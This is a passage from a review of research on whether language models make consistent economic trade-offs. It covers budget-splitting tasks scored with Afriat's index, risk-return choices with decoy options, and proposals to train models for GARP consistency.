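### Dividing 100 points

Budget tasks come closer to measuring a trade-off. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had four models divide 100 points between two accounts in each of 25 rounds. Each account converted points into money at its own rate, and the rates changed between rounds. In the risk version, only one account would pay out, with a 50% chance for each. In the sharing version, one account paid the model and the other paid a stranger. All payments were hypothetical.

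The researchers measured consistency with Afriat's efficiency index, on which 1 is the highest score.

| Who chose | Average index, risk | Average index, sharing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| People, in several similar experiments | 0.881 to 0.980 | 0.860 to 0.967 |

All four models were more consistent than simulated agents that divided their points at random. But a model can get a high score without weighing anything. A model that always put 50 points in each account would score a perfect 1, because an even split maximizes the product of the two amounts. So would a model that always kept everything for itself in the sharing version. To rule out fixed strategies like these, researchers need to check how a model's split changes when the conversion rates change.

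The scores of the two smaller models, Llama and Qwen, fell when the researchers put all 25 rounds in one prompt, and when they offered 21 fixed splits instead of letting the models name any number. The budgets were just as tight in these versions, so scarcity can't explain the lower scores.

Telling the models to act as a person of a certain age, sex or occupation did not significantly change their consistency. But Andrews cites a study by Wen in which expert roles such as "economist" made models' choices substantially less consistent. The effect may depend on the role, the model or the task.

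### When a stated budget doesn't bind

Wang and colleagues discarded any answer that didn't add up to 100 points. Without such a rule, models may not use their whole budget. In *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025), models chose which projects to fund from a fixed budget and often stopped early. One spent only $137,000 of its $500,000. The reason given in its output was that the next project would exceed the budget, but choosing projects by a simple rule used $481,400. When a model leaves most of its budget unspent, the budget doesn't force it to reject the other projects, so those rejections are weak evidence of its values.

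The way a model divides a whole budget may still not reveal an exchange rate between its values. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) asked four commercial models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. All four gave much less to pensions than the two countries spend, and much more to housing and employment. The paper suggests that the models reflect what people talk about rather than what governments pay for, which seems plausible. To find the weights behind such a split, researchers would have to vary how much a euro achieves in each area.

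### Risk, return and a useless third option

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimated a rate from many choices with different terms. They offered 12 models pairs of investments that differed in expected return and risk, and required an answer of a single token, with no reasoning. They assumed that a model scores an investment as

expected return − β × (standard deviation² + expected return²),

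with both quantities in percent. The standard deviation measures risk, and a higher β means that the model gives up more return to avoid it.

Every model was risk-averse, but β, the strength of that aversion, ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose an investment has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. To offset one more percentage point of standard deviation, the expected return would have to rise by about 0.2 points for the least risk-averse model and about 0.9 for the most risk-averse. If the standard deviation were 10%, the least risk-averse model would require a rise of 0.07 points. A model can therefore score investments consistently even though the rate at which it trades return against risk varies from one investment to another.

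A language model gives every possible next token a score before it picks one. When a question offers options "A" and "B", the model therefore always scores both on one scale, whatever it values. These scores are evidence that its values share a common currency only if the scores remain consistent when the question changes.

The models were only partly consistent. They always favoured an investment with more return and less risk, and their choices rarely formed cycles. But the odds of choosing one investment over another often changed when Buchanan and Foster added a third that was worse than both. The average change corresponds to a factor of about 15 for Gemma 4, between five and six for GPT-4o, and less than 1.2 for the smaller Llama 3.1. No fixed set of scores can explain these shifts if the amount of randomness in the choices stays the same.

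The shift matters most in close choices. A factor of 15 can turn an even split into a 94% preference for one investment. But if a model already prefers one investment by 1,000 to 1, the same factor still leaves odds of at least 67 to 1, so the third option can change how strongly the model prefers that investment without changing which one it prefers.

Position mattered here too. When both investments were identical, nine of the 12 models gave one label more than 95% of the weight on average. Buchanan and Foster removed this bias from their estimates by averaging over both orders, but it remains when someone asks a model only once.

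In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models decided whether to accept contracts that they might fail to complete. Their decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, because they mostly accepted contracts when those estimates were above a consistent threshold. Such a threshold implies a rate at which a model trades gains against losses. If a contract pays $1 for success and costs $1 for failure, a threshold of 70% means that losing $1 matters as much as gaining about $2.33. However, Andrews cites work by Yamin and colleagues that found models' stated probabilities don't fully explain their decisions.

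### Training models to be consistent

Developers can also train a model to use a particular exchange rate. Buchanan and Foster chose a value of β, calculated the odds it implied for each pair of investments, and trained Llama 3.1 to match those odds. For targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, the trained models' choices between new pairs gave β estimates of 0.000087 and 0.00456. Training also almost eliminated the bias towards one label. After training, the useless third option influenced choices less under the lower target but more under the higher one. The tests covered only investments, so they don't show whether a model trained to avoid financial risk would also avoid risk when choosing a medical treatment.

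Andrews proposes a training signal that rewards consistency without specifying a particular trade-off rate. A developer would give a model many budgets with different prices, calculate the efficiency index of its choices, and penalize it by one minus the index. The method needs no human ratings or correct answers. The budgets could cover groceries, pensions or time, and the model would have to be consistent only within each setting.

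Andrews has not yet trained a model this way. A model that splits every budget evenly would incur no penalty, so training might teach it that rule instead of a considered trade-off. Andrews also stresses that a consistent model can pursue terrible goals, so developers would still need other training signals. He expects richer tests than the usual two-good tasks to be more demanding. Adding budgets should make a test harder to pass, but Crawford and Tian's results suggest that adding goods without adding budgets would make it easier.

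In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) object that such a penalty could disrupt training in unexpected ways, and that someone has to decide how strong to make it. They build consistency into the training data instead. Their model, Amazon's Chronos-2, forecasts series of numbers and is not a language model. They simulated 50,000 shoppers, each facing 50 budgets for three goods. For each budget, a program drew random purchases until it found one that kept the shopper's record consistent with GARP.

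After training on these records, Chronos-2 used the first 35 choices of each of 154 real people in an earlier experiment to predict their later choices. Compared with before training, its error was 31% lower for the next choice and 17% to 18% lower over the next five, ten or fifteen choices.

Training on artificial shoppers therefore helped the model predict real people's purchases, although only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP themselves. Both tasks involved predicting purchases from budgets, so this is limited evidence that the benefit carries over to other tasks. The study also didn't test whether the model's own choices became more consistent. Some of the gain may come from learning how budgets work, for example that people usually buy less of a good when its price rises. Comparing the model before and after training can't separate this from the effect of consistency.

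The evidence that training carries over to other tasks is better when the training concerns probabilities. Andrews reports that Qiu and colleagues trained models to imitate correct belief updating, and that the models also improved on new tasks. Chandak and colleagues rewarded models for accurate forecasts, and the forecasts became more consistent with one another, although the researchers had not rewarded consistency. It is unclear whether training on values would have similar effects, because nothing outside the model determines the right exchange rate between, say, friendship and money.

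Ordinary training from human feedback may also encourage a single scale, because it usually assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Some newer methods drop this assumption and allow preferences that form cycles. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, noted in March that no study had run GARP tests on models trained with these methods. Neither the studies Andrews reviewed in August nor the ladder and investment experiments fill this gap. If models trained with a single score passed GARP tests more often than otherwise similar models trained without one, the training formula would explain their consistency better than scarcity would.

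### Limits on thinking, size and money

Turning reasoning off limits how much computation a model can do before it answers. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models followed four standard axioms of choice, including completeness and transitivity, more closely with reasoning on. The GPT-5.4 results on the ladders were similar. This suggests that thinking less makes models less likely to behave as if they had one scale, as expected if comparing values takes thought. But GLM-4.5-Hybrid showed the opposite pattern. The ladder study also used a different prompt for reasoning models, with an instruction to take their time, so extra computation may not explain the whole difference.

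*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the values models favoured in short answers with those they favoured in longer answers containing five or ten arguments. Models with additional training on human values were more consistent between the two. This is evidence about whether a model's priorities are stable, but not about the rates at which it trades one value for another.

*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) limited the number of tokens that models could generate, and found that which model scored best depended on the limit. The study measured correct answers, not values. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Qwen-3 32B ran out of tokens before finishing 59.7% of its answers on GPQA, a difficult science test. Researchers who tested values this way would have to distinguish a model that changed its priorities from one that hadn't finished comparing the options.

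Comparisons between models of different sizes are also hard to interpret. The middle-sized of the three GPT-5.4 models was the most consistent on the ladders, so consistency did not steadily rise or fall with capacity. Developers may train models of different sizes in different ways, which could hide an effect of capacity or create the appearance of one.

Stating a budget changes only the prompt. In the points task, a model that puts everything in one account gets another 100 points in the next round and loses nothing it could have used elsewhere. In none of these experiments does a model use up a real resource on one value and so has less left for another.

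Researchers could give an AI agent a fixed number of tokens to divide between two jobs, such as fixing errors in a program and answering users' questions. They could then reduce the allowance and use GARP to test whether the agent's choices became more consistent. They would also have to vary how many tokens each job required, so that the budget lines crossed.
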